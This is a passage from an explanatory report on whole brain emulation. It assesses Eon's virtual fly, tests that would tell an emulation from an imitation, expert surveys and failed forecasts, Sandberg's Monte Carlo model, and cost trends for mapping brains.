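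The model comes close to Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, since it has nearly all the neurons, a measured connectome and spikes. But it leaves out the neurons' shapes, learning, hormones and nearly all internal states. It can't represent, for example, that a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from a full one.

### What controls Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Dots in the shape of a fly brain flicker beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and the announcement described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

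Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more careful account. The team joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, and added Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates its response. The software then reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

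| Behaviour | What the brain model does | What carries out the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in the neuron type oDN1 sets the forward speed | A ready-made controller, trained to imitate real flies, coordinates the six legs |
| Turning | Activity in DNa01 and DNa02 sets the direction | The same walking controller |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons, which activate the antennal grooming neurons | A ready-made controller moves the front legs |
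| Feeding | Sugar activates taste neurons, which activate MN9 | A preset movement in the body model |
| Reacting to sights | Activity enters the brain model but has little effect on behaviour | None |
| Escaping | An approaching object activates escape neurons | None, because Eon has not connected escape to the body |

The brain model therefore helps to choose when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, and the body's controllers determine how it performs each action. Eon's engineers also partly determine the choice, because they set by hand how strongly each sensation activates the brain and how much each command neuron affects the body. The company compares its command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which is reasonable for a handful of behaviours. But a fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and they work in groups.

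The biggest omission is the ventral nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated movement. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a fly's brain and cord and shows that motor neurons are influenced mainly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body, through short local loops. Eon's fly replaces these with software. Connectomes that include the cord now exist, so a future version could model those loops.

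### The digital sphinx

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script could replace Eon's brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation research, also warns that the body model's built-in walking cycle can turn even random signals into steps.

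Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd animal by connecting a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, and the combined animal, which they called a digital sphinx, learned to walk like a fly. The worm's connections stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in the translating network.

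The sphinx shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence for a realistic brain, but it is less useful as a direct comparison with Eon's fly because accounts differ on how Eon joined its model's parts. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, but Eon's account describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

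The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* found gaps in that work too. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so the worm's circuit might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. To find out, the team would have needed to replace the circuit with a random network and see whether the fly still walked, but they had not. One reviewer also doubted that a worm's connectome would do as well at less rhythmic behaviours, such as navigating by sight.

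Shiu accepted much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. But if any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's 2024 model already was one, before it had a body. Eon connected existing models in a working loop, which is useful engineering. This added little evidence about the brain model, because the 2024 study had already shown the pathways for feeding and grooming.

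### Tests that separate an emulation from an imitation

The easiest test is to replace the brain with something that should not work. The sphinx's reviewers suggested a random network, a simple dynamical system, or the same connectome with its connections shuffled. If the animal still behaves just as well, the real wiring was not responsible for the behaviour. Anyone with the code can run this test, and developers should report the result alongside any video.

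Predicting brain activity is more demanding. Researchers fit the model to some recordings and test its predictions against the rest, which should include situations absent from the first set. No two flies respond identically, so a sensible target is for the model to differ from a real fly no more than real flies differ from each other.

A fly also has a ring of neurons that tracks its heading. A bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's brain model produces this bump. Checking for the bump is a good test of any fly emulation, as long as nobody has tuned the model to produce it.

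Testing a model on held-out activity cannot settle the matter, though, because Wang and colleagues' model of mouse visual cortex would pass a loose version of this test even though it is only a simulation.

Perturbation is a stronger test because it checks how neurons in the model affect one another, as well as the model's outputs. Researchers silence or activate a neuron in the animal and its counterpart in the model, then compare the effects on other neurons and on behaviour. A model that has only learned to match ordinary activity will often predict these effects incorrectly.

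How much a test shows depends on the choice of neurons. Silencing DNa02 might impair turning in a real fly, and it would in Eon's virtual fly, but only because Eon assigned that neuron to steering. A fair test would choose neurons at random from those whose roles the builders did not enter by hand, and the team would publish its predictions before anyone did the experiment. Shiu and colleagues' feeding experiments are a start, but they tested a circuit that biologists already knew a lot about.

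Learning is the hardest of these tests. A fly that smells an odour while getting an electric shock will later avoid that odour. An emulation should learn to do the same after the same number of shocks, through changes in the corresponding synapses, and forget at a similar rate. Shiu's model, Eon's fly and the human-scale simulations from Fudan and LineShine would all fail, because their synapses never change.

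A stricter version would train the living fly first, then map its brain and run the model. If the map had captured the memory, the virtual fly would avoid the odour without ever receiving a shock.

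## What experts have predicted, and how earlier dates turned out

No model has passed the harder of these tests even for a fly, so any date for a human brain is a long extrapolation. In 2024 three researchers asked neuroscientists when a human brain might be emulated. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by 2125, 25 years after Kaku's deadline.

### The survey of 312 neuroscientists

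For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie invited two groups: people who had published on engrams (the physical traces that memories leave in the brain), and people whose email addresses appeared in the 2022–2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| Group | Working addresses | Responses | Response rate | Finished the survey | Reward |
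|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram researchers | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

More than 90% of the people invited did not respond, and those who did may differ from the rest. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that brain emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented. But almost 90% of the respondents came from COSYNE, so the results mostly reflect the views of people in computational and systems neuroscience. The questions about dates also came near the end, after some people had quit the survey, so fewer than 312 people may have answered them.

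The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The medians were:

| | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
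| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to choose the closest year from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, with "never" as the last option. Someone who expected a human emulation in 2105 should have chosen 2095, and someone who expected it in 2112 should have chosen 2125. If everyone followed this rule, the median view lies between 2110 and about 2137. However, someone who simply thought "some time next century" would probably also have picked 2125. The list is therefore imprecise around 2100, the year that matters most for Kaku's prediction.

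Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% answers gives roughly a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2100. This crude estimate suggests that the typical respondent thought emulation by then was unlikely but plausible.

The survey covered only emulation, but Kaku's end point also requires understanding the brain, which could take longer. However, the survey's definition of emulation is much stricter than Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum, so a minimal emulation of a human brain could arrive well before the dates in the table.

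### Disagreement over how much detail matters

Just over 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than finer molecular details. Respondents agreed much less about what a scientist would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain. Most thought structures about 500 nanometres across would matter, and most thought the arrangement of atoms within molecules would not. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no clear consensus between those two scales, although a majority said a scientist would need the types and positions of at least some individual molecules.

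Any predicted date depends heavily on how much detail a brain map needs. If connections and synapse sizes are enough, the remaining problems in mapping are mainly cost and speed. If individual molecules matter, researchers will also need much better ways to label them.

Medians can also hide disagreement. When respondents estimated the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also tended to think their colleagues would answer as they did, so many probably don't realise how divided their field is.

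Respondents gave a median 40% chance that someone could in theory emulate a particular animal from a perfect map of its preserved brain if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded that animal's own brain cells.

### Dates for simulating a human brain

In March 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM predicted that computers would be able to simulate the workings of the human brain by 2018. Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say* reports his estimate that this would require 38 quadrillion operations a second and 3,584 terabytes of memory. Both figures were more than 400 times what IBM's BlueGene supercomputer offered at the time.

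Modha was roughly right about the hardware. His figures are close to more recent estimates for simulating a brain with point neurons, and by 2018 the fastest supercomputers exceeded his speed target. But nobody had used such a machine to simulate a working human brain. Even Fudan University's simulation, published four years after Modha's deadline, ran far slower than a real brain and used randomly drawn connections.

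On 22 July 2009, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer and that "we can do it within 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the TED audience. Noah Hutton decided to make the documentary *In Silico* (Film Platform, 2024) after seeing the talk. Every other scientist he could find had told him that the answers to the deepest questions about the brain might be centuries away.

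Exactly ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) concluded that Markram "did not succeed." As of November 2025, the most ambitious simulation with the kind of detail he wanted was the Allen Institute's, which covered only the cortex of a mouse.

Markram and Modha gave almost the same date but disagreed about what counts as a brain simulation. In November 2009 Modha announced that his team had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's, and the work won a major supercomputing prize. Markram wrote an open letter to IBM calling it a "hoax" and a "scam". Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, explained that Modha's neurons had only a cell body and simplified spikes, while Markram's had branches and ion channels. Neither model had senses or muscles, and the activity of both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like the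 brain activity of an active cat.

In his paper on the cat simulation, Modha moved his date for the human brain to 2019 and narrowed the claim to simulating its "basic elements" in real time. Sejnowski expected such a simulation to resemble, at best, the brain of a baby, "or perhaps a psychotic one". He also reported that some people expected the first wave of results from reverse engineering the brain within the decade, which he thought was becoming plausible. He didn't say what would count as a result, so nobody can tell whether that forecast came true.

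### What Blue Brain delivered

Blue Brain ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 with money from the Swiss government. The Blue Brain Project counts around 300 papers and 18 million lines of code among its results. Its largest models were of rodent brains, and Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* includes these three:

| Year | Model | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Wiring of the whole mouse neocortex | 10 million | 88 billion |
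| 2023 | A circuit in the mouse thalamus | 14,000 | 6 million |
| 2023 | Part of a young rat's cortex | Over 4 million | Over 14 billion |

The 2019 model is a set of rules that software uses to generate a statistically plausible mouse cortex. Nobody traced its 88 billion connections in an animal. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists "70M" neurons and "88B" synapses modelled, but the two figures do not appear to describe one model of a whole mouse brain. The synapse count matches the 2019 model, which has only 10 million neurons.

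The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* uses "mission accomplished" to mean overcoming most of the major obstacles to semi-automatically building models of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. The mouse models represent an average mouse, not a particular one, and simplify the less familiar regions.

This is an achievement. Other researchers can use the software and data, and a non-profit foundation took over the work in 2025. But a model of an average mouse brain with statistical wiring falls well short of what Markram promised in 2009. It also lacks a measured connectome, so it does not meet the minimum for an emulation.

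### What the Human Brain Project delivered

Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in October 2013. He said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project had not done this by 2023, so he missed a second deadline.

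The original proposal was more careful. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes its aim as building computing infrastructure for a global effort "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project's immediate job was to build the infrastructure, and the quoted sentence set no date for the emulation.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter to the European Commission, and the total later reached several hundred. Mediators told the project to choose a few concrete goals it could achieve in the time available, and in February 2015 its board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger one.

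The European Union had promised the Human Brain Project €1 billion in total, but the project received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe all of that as EU funding. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the total includes contributions from partners, which fits Scientific American's figure of €406 million from the EU.

About 500 researchers at 155 institutions took part, and they produced more than 3,000 publications. The main results were:

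- a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain areas, which helped researchers find six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex
- a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses
- personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery, which doctors tested in a trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals
- two families of computer hardware that imitate some features of neurons
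- EBRAINS, an online platform of brain data, models and software.

EBRAINS received another €38 million from the European Commission in January 2024. The platform was also central to how the project measured its success. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it.

The project arguably built useful tools, but it did not explain the human brain or reach the goal that made it famous, which was to simulate the whole of it. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Pipa and colleagues are much more positive about the project, but they accept that science still does not fully understand the human brain.

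### Dates for understanding the brain

Critics have mocked Ray Kurzweil for a prediction he did not make, that scientists would reverse engineer the brain by 2020. Ganapati wrote in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a 2010 report for Wired, that Kurzweil thought the job might be "only a decade away", but none of the report's direct quotations from him includes a date. The biologist PZ Myers then spread the 2020 claim further by attacking it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked Kurzweil when people could build a functioning artificial brain, and he replied that he had "consistently said 2029".

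Kurzweil was not necessarily predicting a simulation of every neuron. He told his audience in 2010 that the real objective was to understand the brain's principles of operation, and he thought those principles could be fairly compact. His argument, as Ganapati reports it, starts from the genome:

1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of it is repetitive, so compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
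3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a human brain. But the genome contains instructions for growing a brain, and they only work with the chemistry of a living embryo. They don't list the connections in the finished brain. Storing those connections would take at least 3.4 petabytes, more than 100 million times Kurzweil's figure. Kurzweil accepted that a simulated brain would also need knowledge and training. His argument gives some reason to hope for a compact design for a brain-like learning machine, but it is little help in predicting how soon anyone could decode an adult brain.

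The psychologist Gary Marcus gave a much later date. In Nautilus' *Will We Reverse-Engineer the Human Brain Within 50 Years?*, an interview from about 2013, he thought scientists might reverse-engineer the brain in 50 years, or by about 2063. He complained that much brain research shows where the brain performs a computation but not how, which he compared to explaining politics by saying that it all happens in the Capitol building.

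Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was even more pessimistic. He disputed Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought the software for human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent system built from scratch. He thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

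Honan reports on the website Big Think that Allen compared the task to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse engineer a jet engine. Allen expected biology's complexity to slow progress however fast computers improved. Kurzweil dismissed this as "scientist's pessimism", arguing that researchers struggling with the next set of problems cannot picture a technology ten generations ahead.

Brain-mapping tools have improved enormously since the two men argued, as Kurzweil would expect. But researchers' long failure to emulate the worm supports Allen's view that better tools don't automatically lead to understanding.

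### Dates for emulating a brain

The Allen Institute, which Allen founded with his sister Jody, is now more optimistic than he was. In May 2026 it wrote that scientists believe human brain emulation will eventually happen, and that it is probably "a few decades away". Emulation would require something like a whole data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

The institute also reports that scientists think full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could arrive between 2029 and 2034. Yet the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave only a 10% chance of a worm emulation by 2035. The forecasts most likely differ because Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which the institute was summarising, sets a lower bar for "emulation" than the survey did. If no fly or zebrafish model meets even that lower bar by 2034, the institute's estimate of a "few decades" for a human brain will look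 too optimistic.

The McGovern Institute interviewed six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2026, and none gave a date for a human brain. According to the article's introduction, researchers expect a complete wiring map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, which would mean 2036 to 2041. That is two or three times as long as Schons thinks a well-funded project would need.

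Their views on whether the larger goal is achievable varied widely. Ila Fiete, who studies how brains compute, thought moving a mind to a machine could be possible, but said researchers have not yet shown that they can infer what neurons do across a whole brain. Alan Jasanoff, a biological engineer, found it hard to imagine with current knowledge, but added "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, said scientists have not agreed on how accurate a model has to be.

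### Forecasts of machine intelligence

People often confuse these dates with forecasts of when computers will match or exceed human intelligence. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman machine intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 (Markoff, 2016), which could happen without anyone decoding a brain.

IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017) asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil again said 2029. Marcus expected machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people in 20 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to one about machines as intelligent and conscious as humans, which he said were well over 100 years away.

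Only the economist Robin Hanson made his date depend on brain emulation. He expected computers as capable as the brain within "a century or so" if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they did not. He did not predict that emulation would succeed. The progress of AI since 2017 makes two to four centuries look far too long, but it is not evidence of whether he was right about emulation.

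### Why the dates differ

Putting the forecasts side by side shows how much depends on what each person was dating.

| What would happen | Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers simulate the workings of a human brain | Modha | 2009 | 2018 | Missed |
| A human brain in a computer | Markram | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
| A simulation of the human brain at the level of cells | Markram | About 2013 | 2023 | Missed |
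| A functioning artificial brain | Kurzweil | 2013 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Emulation of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish | Allen Institute | 2026 | 2029–2034 | Not yet due |
| A complete wiring map of a mouse brain | McGovern Institute | 2026 | 2036–2041 | Not yet due |
| Reverse engineering of the human brain | Marcus | About 2013 | About 2063 | Not yet due |
| Emulation of a human brain | Allen Institute | 2026 | A few decades away | Not yet due |
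| Emulation of a human brain, at even odds | Median in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | 2125 | Not yet due |

All three forecasts that have come due were wrong, but short forecasts come due first, so this record covers only the boldest predictions, made by two people. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a human brain within ten years, but much weaker evidence against Marcus's forecast of 50 years or Kaku's of the end of the century.

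A forecaster's field and surroundings probably affect the forecast too. Sejnowski observed that physicists and engineers who look at a neuron tend to see something simple, while biologists see something complicated. Davy Deng, one of the MIT researchers, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while in Boston he gets suspicious looks. However, the 2024 survey found no clear difference between laboratory scientists' and theorists' estimates of how likely a preserved brain was to still contain readable memories. It did not report a similar comparison for predicted dates.

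Some of the disagreement is about money. Schons's estimate for a mouse map assumes that the work is funded. The survey asked when an emulation will exist, so respondents also had to guess whether anyone would fund one. Someone who believed that the science needs 40 years of well-funded work could still answer 2125 if they doubted that funding would come soon.

Forecasters may also gain from giving an early date. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, doubted that the Human Brain Project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". The Allen Institute's optimistic article promotes a report that one of the institute's scientists helped write. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and another wrote a book arguing that people should abolish death, partly through brain preservation. Their interests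 could have influenced which questions they asked, but the respondents supplied the dates.

When Kaku published his book, Markram and Modha were forecasting a simulated human brain within the decade. Kaku allowed about 80 years longer for full understanding. He had less reason to promise quick results, since he was not asking anyone to fund a brain project.

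## How a date for human brain emulation is calculated

Most of these forecasters gave a date without showing how they reached it. A forecaster can instead divide the job into stages, estimate when each will finish, and combine the estimates. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) does this with a program that picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates when a human brain emulation would arrive. The program repeats this 100,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertainty about the parts affects the final date.

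### Sandberg's model

Sandberg assumes that an emulation requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each run has seven steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on neurons with detailed electrical behaviour, but some runs need more detail and others less.
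2. Work out the computing power, C, which that level of detail requires.
3. Draw a budget for the computer, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with small budgets as likely as large ones on a logarithmic scale.
4. Draw a future path for computing power per dollar, M(t), by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
5. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
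6. Add a scanning time to that year, from a distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Separately, add a time for the neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run the work starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware is ready in 2058. Scanning finishes in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2065, so the emulation arrives in 2065. Getting the hardware 20 years earlier would not change that date.

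Because every stage has to finish, the combined date is usually later than the date for any one stage. If three independent stages each had a 50% chance of finishing by 2060, the chance of all three finishing by then would be 12.5%. The effect is weaker in Sandberg's model, where scanning and neuroscience start in the same year.

### What the model gives

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on computing costs and also replaced the S-shaped curve with an exponential one, which never flattens. The dates in the table are based only on the runs in which emulation is achieved.

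| Computing costs | Runs that never succeed | First quarter of successes by | Median | Three quarters by | Last stage to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's 2001 data, S-shaped curve | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | Neuroscience in 51% of runs, hardware in 32% |
| Koh and Magee's 2006 data, S-shaped curve | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | Hardware in 56%, neuroscience in 35% |
| Exponential curve | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Usually hardware |

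The median of 2059 comes from the first versions of the paper, and 2064 from version 1.2. The 2064 figure does not come from the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg wrote with Nick Bostrom. The 2014 model did use the roadmap's levels of detail and its counts of the brain's components.

These medians cover only the runs in which an emulation arrives, a condition people often leave out when they quote them. In the 2064 version, a fifth of runs never succeed, so the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40% and does not reach 50% until the early 2070s. In the 2059 version, the chance by 2059 is about 25% and never reaches 50%.

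The results imply that the chance of an emulation by 2100, Kaku's deadline, is between 60% and 80% in the 2064 version, between 37% and 49% in the 2059 version, and just under 25% with the exponential curve. Sandberg changed only the forecast of computing costs between these versions.

The 20% failure rate counts only runs in which computers never become powerful enough. Sandberg assumes that brains are computable and that scientists will eventually learn to interpret the scans, because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they won't. He also leaves out the cost of energy, although some of his scenarios would need more electricity than the world produces. He describes the inputs as his own guesses and recommends taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

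### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to the S-shaped curve. With that curve, the cost of computing eventually stops falling, and in the early version it was close to its floor by about 2040. The model also assumes that budgets never grow. Hanson accepted that progress would slow, but he found it very implausible that artificial computing would remain more expensive than biological brains forever.

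Sandberg concedes that a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast amounts of computing whatever the physical limits, which is a good objection to the runs that never succeed. With an exponential curve that has no such limit, every run eventually succeeds. But the median date moves later, to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-run trend instead of the faster progress after 2000.

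Hardware matters less if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10 quintillion operations a second. That is far more than their per-neuron figures for the mouse would suggest. Schons still thinks about 20,000 GPUs could run a simple version slowly. At $50,000 each, Sandberg's largest budget would buy that many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 report, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

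If so, neuroscience will probably finish last, and people may get little warning. Sandberg points out that when hardware is the last stage, researchers can emulate smaller animals first, so everyone can see that human emulation is approaching. When neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure.

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale described scenarios instead of calculating probabilities, and thought emulation by 2063 was the most likely outcome. They included a simulated body and environment, which Sandberg does not treat as a separate stage. One of their two largest uncertainties was whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect data inside living brains. Sandberg has no separate stage for recording living brains either, so his broad allowance for neuroscience has to cover any delay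 in it.

### Extrapolating the cost of a map

A simpler method is to extend a trend. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 for small animals in 2025, a 165-fold drop. Zanichelli and colleagues include preparation, slicing, scanning, tracing and proofreading in these figures. The cost halved about 7.4 times in 39 years, or once every 5.3 years. If that continues, the price in year t will be:

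p(t) = $100 × 2^(−(t − 2025)/5.3)

Mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each, so the table also shows the dates for a trend that starts there.

| Price per neuron | Cost of a human map | Date, starting from $100 | Date, starting from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $860 billion | 2043 | 2060 |
| $1 | $86 billion | 2060 | 2078 |
| $0.10 | $8.6 billion | 2078 | 2095 |
| $0.01 | $860 million | 2095 | 2113 |

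Schons thinks the cost of mapping a human brain would begin to be comparable to that of past scientific megaprojects at about $0.10 a neuron. On this trend, the price would fall to that level in 2078 or 2095, not long before Kaku's deadline.

The trend is crude because it relies on two points from different animals, and costs did not fall steadily between them. In his guide, Schons describes a long pause after the worm map, followed by big improvements in the 2010s, so the recent pace has been faster than the average.

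*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030, three decades ahead of the trend. The cost was $100 in 2025, so it would have to halve every nine months. The projection is based on a budget for a mouse project that makes several maps, spreads the cost of equipment across them, and needs very little human proofreading. The first mouse map in Schons's budget would cost $200–300 million, or $3 to $4 a neuron. No whole-mouse project is near completion in 2026, so $1 by 2030 looks unlikely, especially for a human brain.

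*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) is more optimistic and suggests that a human brain could be mapped within ten years for less than $1 billion. It cites an estimate of $7 million for each mouse brain map, after $10 million of initial spending, if protein barcodes eliminate the cost of proofreading. More efficient barcodes could then make imaging another 20 times cheaper. At that point, mapping a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would cost about $350,000, and mapping a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres at the same rate would cost $840 million. This calculation assumes that researchers can barcode a living person's whole brain, which nobody has a practical way to do.

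These dates are for a wiring map. An emulation also needs the rules that neurons follow, and the technology for recording their activity is much further behind. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says researchers' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, the 860,000-fold gap between today's best mouse recordings and a whole human brain would close in about 85 years, around 2110. (The steeper trend implied by Schons's recording figures gave 55 years.) Schons thinks recording a whole human brain could take centuries, or be impossible. An emulation in 2060 would therefore depend on inferring most of the neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, which nobody has shown to work in a mammal.

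### Schons's estimates by stage

Schons bases his dates on interviews with researchers, technological trends and his own budgets. He assumes generous funding, and the mouse and human dates are his optimistic ones.

| Stage | Time or date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate a fly or young fish | 3–8 years | About $100 million |
| Trace neurons without human proofreaders | 3–5 years | $5–50 million |
| Test whether structure can predict activity | 2–10 years | $50–100 million |
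| Map the first mouse brain | About 5 years | $200–300 million |
| Emulate a mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Emulate a human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

Teams could work on the first three stages at the same time. Schons's more cautious estimates add 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which would put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also says the costs could easily be ten times as high. His latest date falls just within Kaku's deadline, but only for a generic human brain, since he does not expect the first emulation to preserve a particular person's memories and personality.

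The budget for the fly or fish is the most detailed. It allows $25 million for recording 50 whole brains while researchers stimulate them, $50 million for mapping the same brains, $10 million for a virtual body and related experiments, and a 20% reserve. But Schons puts a question mark in place of a dollar figure for further experiments on how connections grow and disappear and how neuromodulators interact. His definition of a faithful emulation requires both, so the $100 million total leaves out an unknown part of the cost.

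The human estimate is also hard to reconcile with his other figures. Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, yet he expects the entire first emulation to cost tens of billions. If a $50 billion budget went entirely to the map, it would have to cost less than $0.60 a neuron. To reach that price by 2048, costs would have to halve about every three years from 2025, nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend.

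Schons's reasoning about the step from mouse to human also points to a later date. He calculates that if costs fall at the pace of Moore's law, it would take about 20 years to make up the difference in size between the two brains, which gives 2055 if a mouse brain is emulated in 2035. He notes that this could take less than a decade if costs fell as quickly as those of DNA sequencing, but he prefers conservative estimates because many methods that work in mice are unethical or impractical in people. The late 2040s are therefore best read as an optimistic scenario in which nearly everything goes well.

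### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and can revise them as news arrives. In late October 2025, the estimate for its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on forecasts from 173 people. The question stays open until the end of 2100.

That date is about half a century earlier than the median in the survey of neuroscientists. The two groups were probably judging different achievements, since the survey defined emulation very strictly. Metaculus forecasters may also expect more help from AI. Nobody can check their accuracy on this question for decades, so the estimate is useful mainly as a summary of what interested amateurs and professionals currently think.

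Metaculus forecasters do not seem to expect advanced AI to deliver an emulation quickly. In November 2025, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) stood at 1% with 76 forecasters. In October 2025, 434 forecasters on *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1.3% chance that emulation will be the first way anyone achieves human-level digital intelligence.

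### How much AI could shorten the work

AI could bring about brain emulation earlier than any of the trend-based dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. A large survey it cites gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. If those forecasts are right, AI at least as capable as human researchers will be available for much of the remaining work on emulation.

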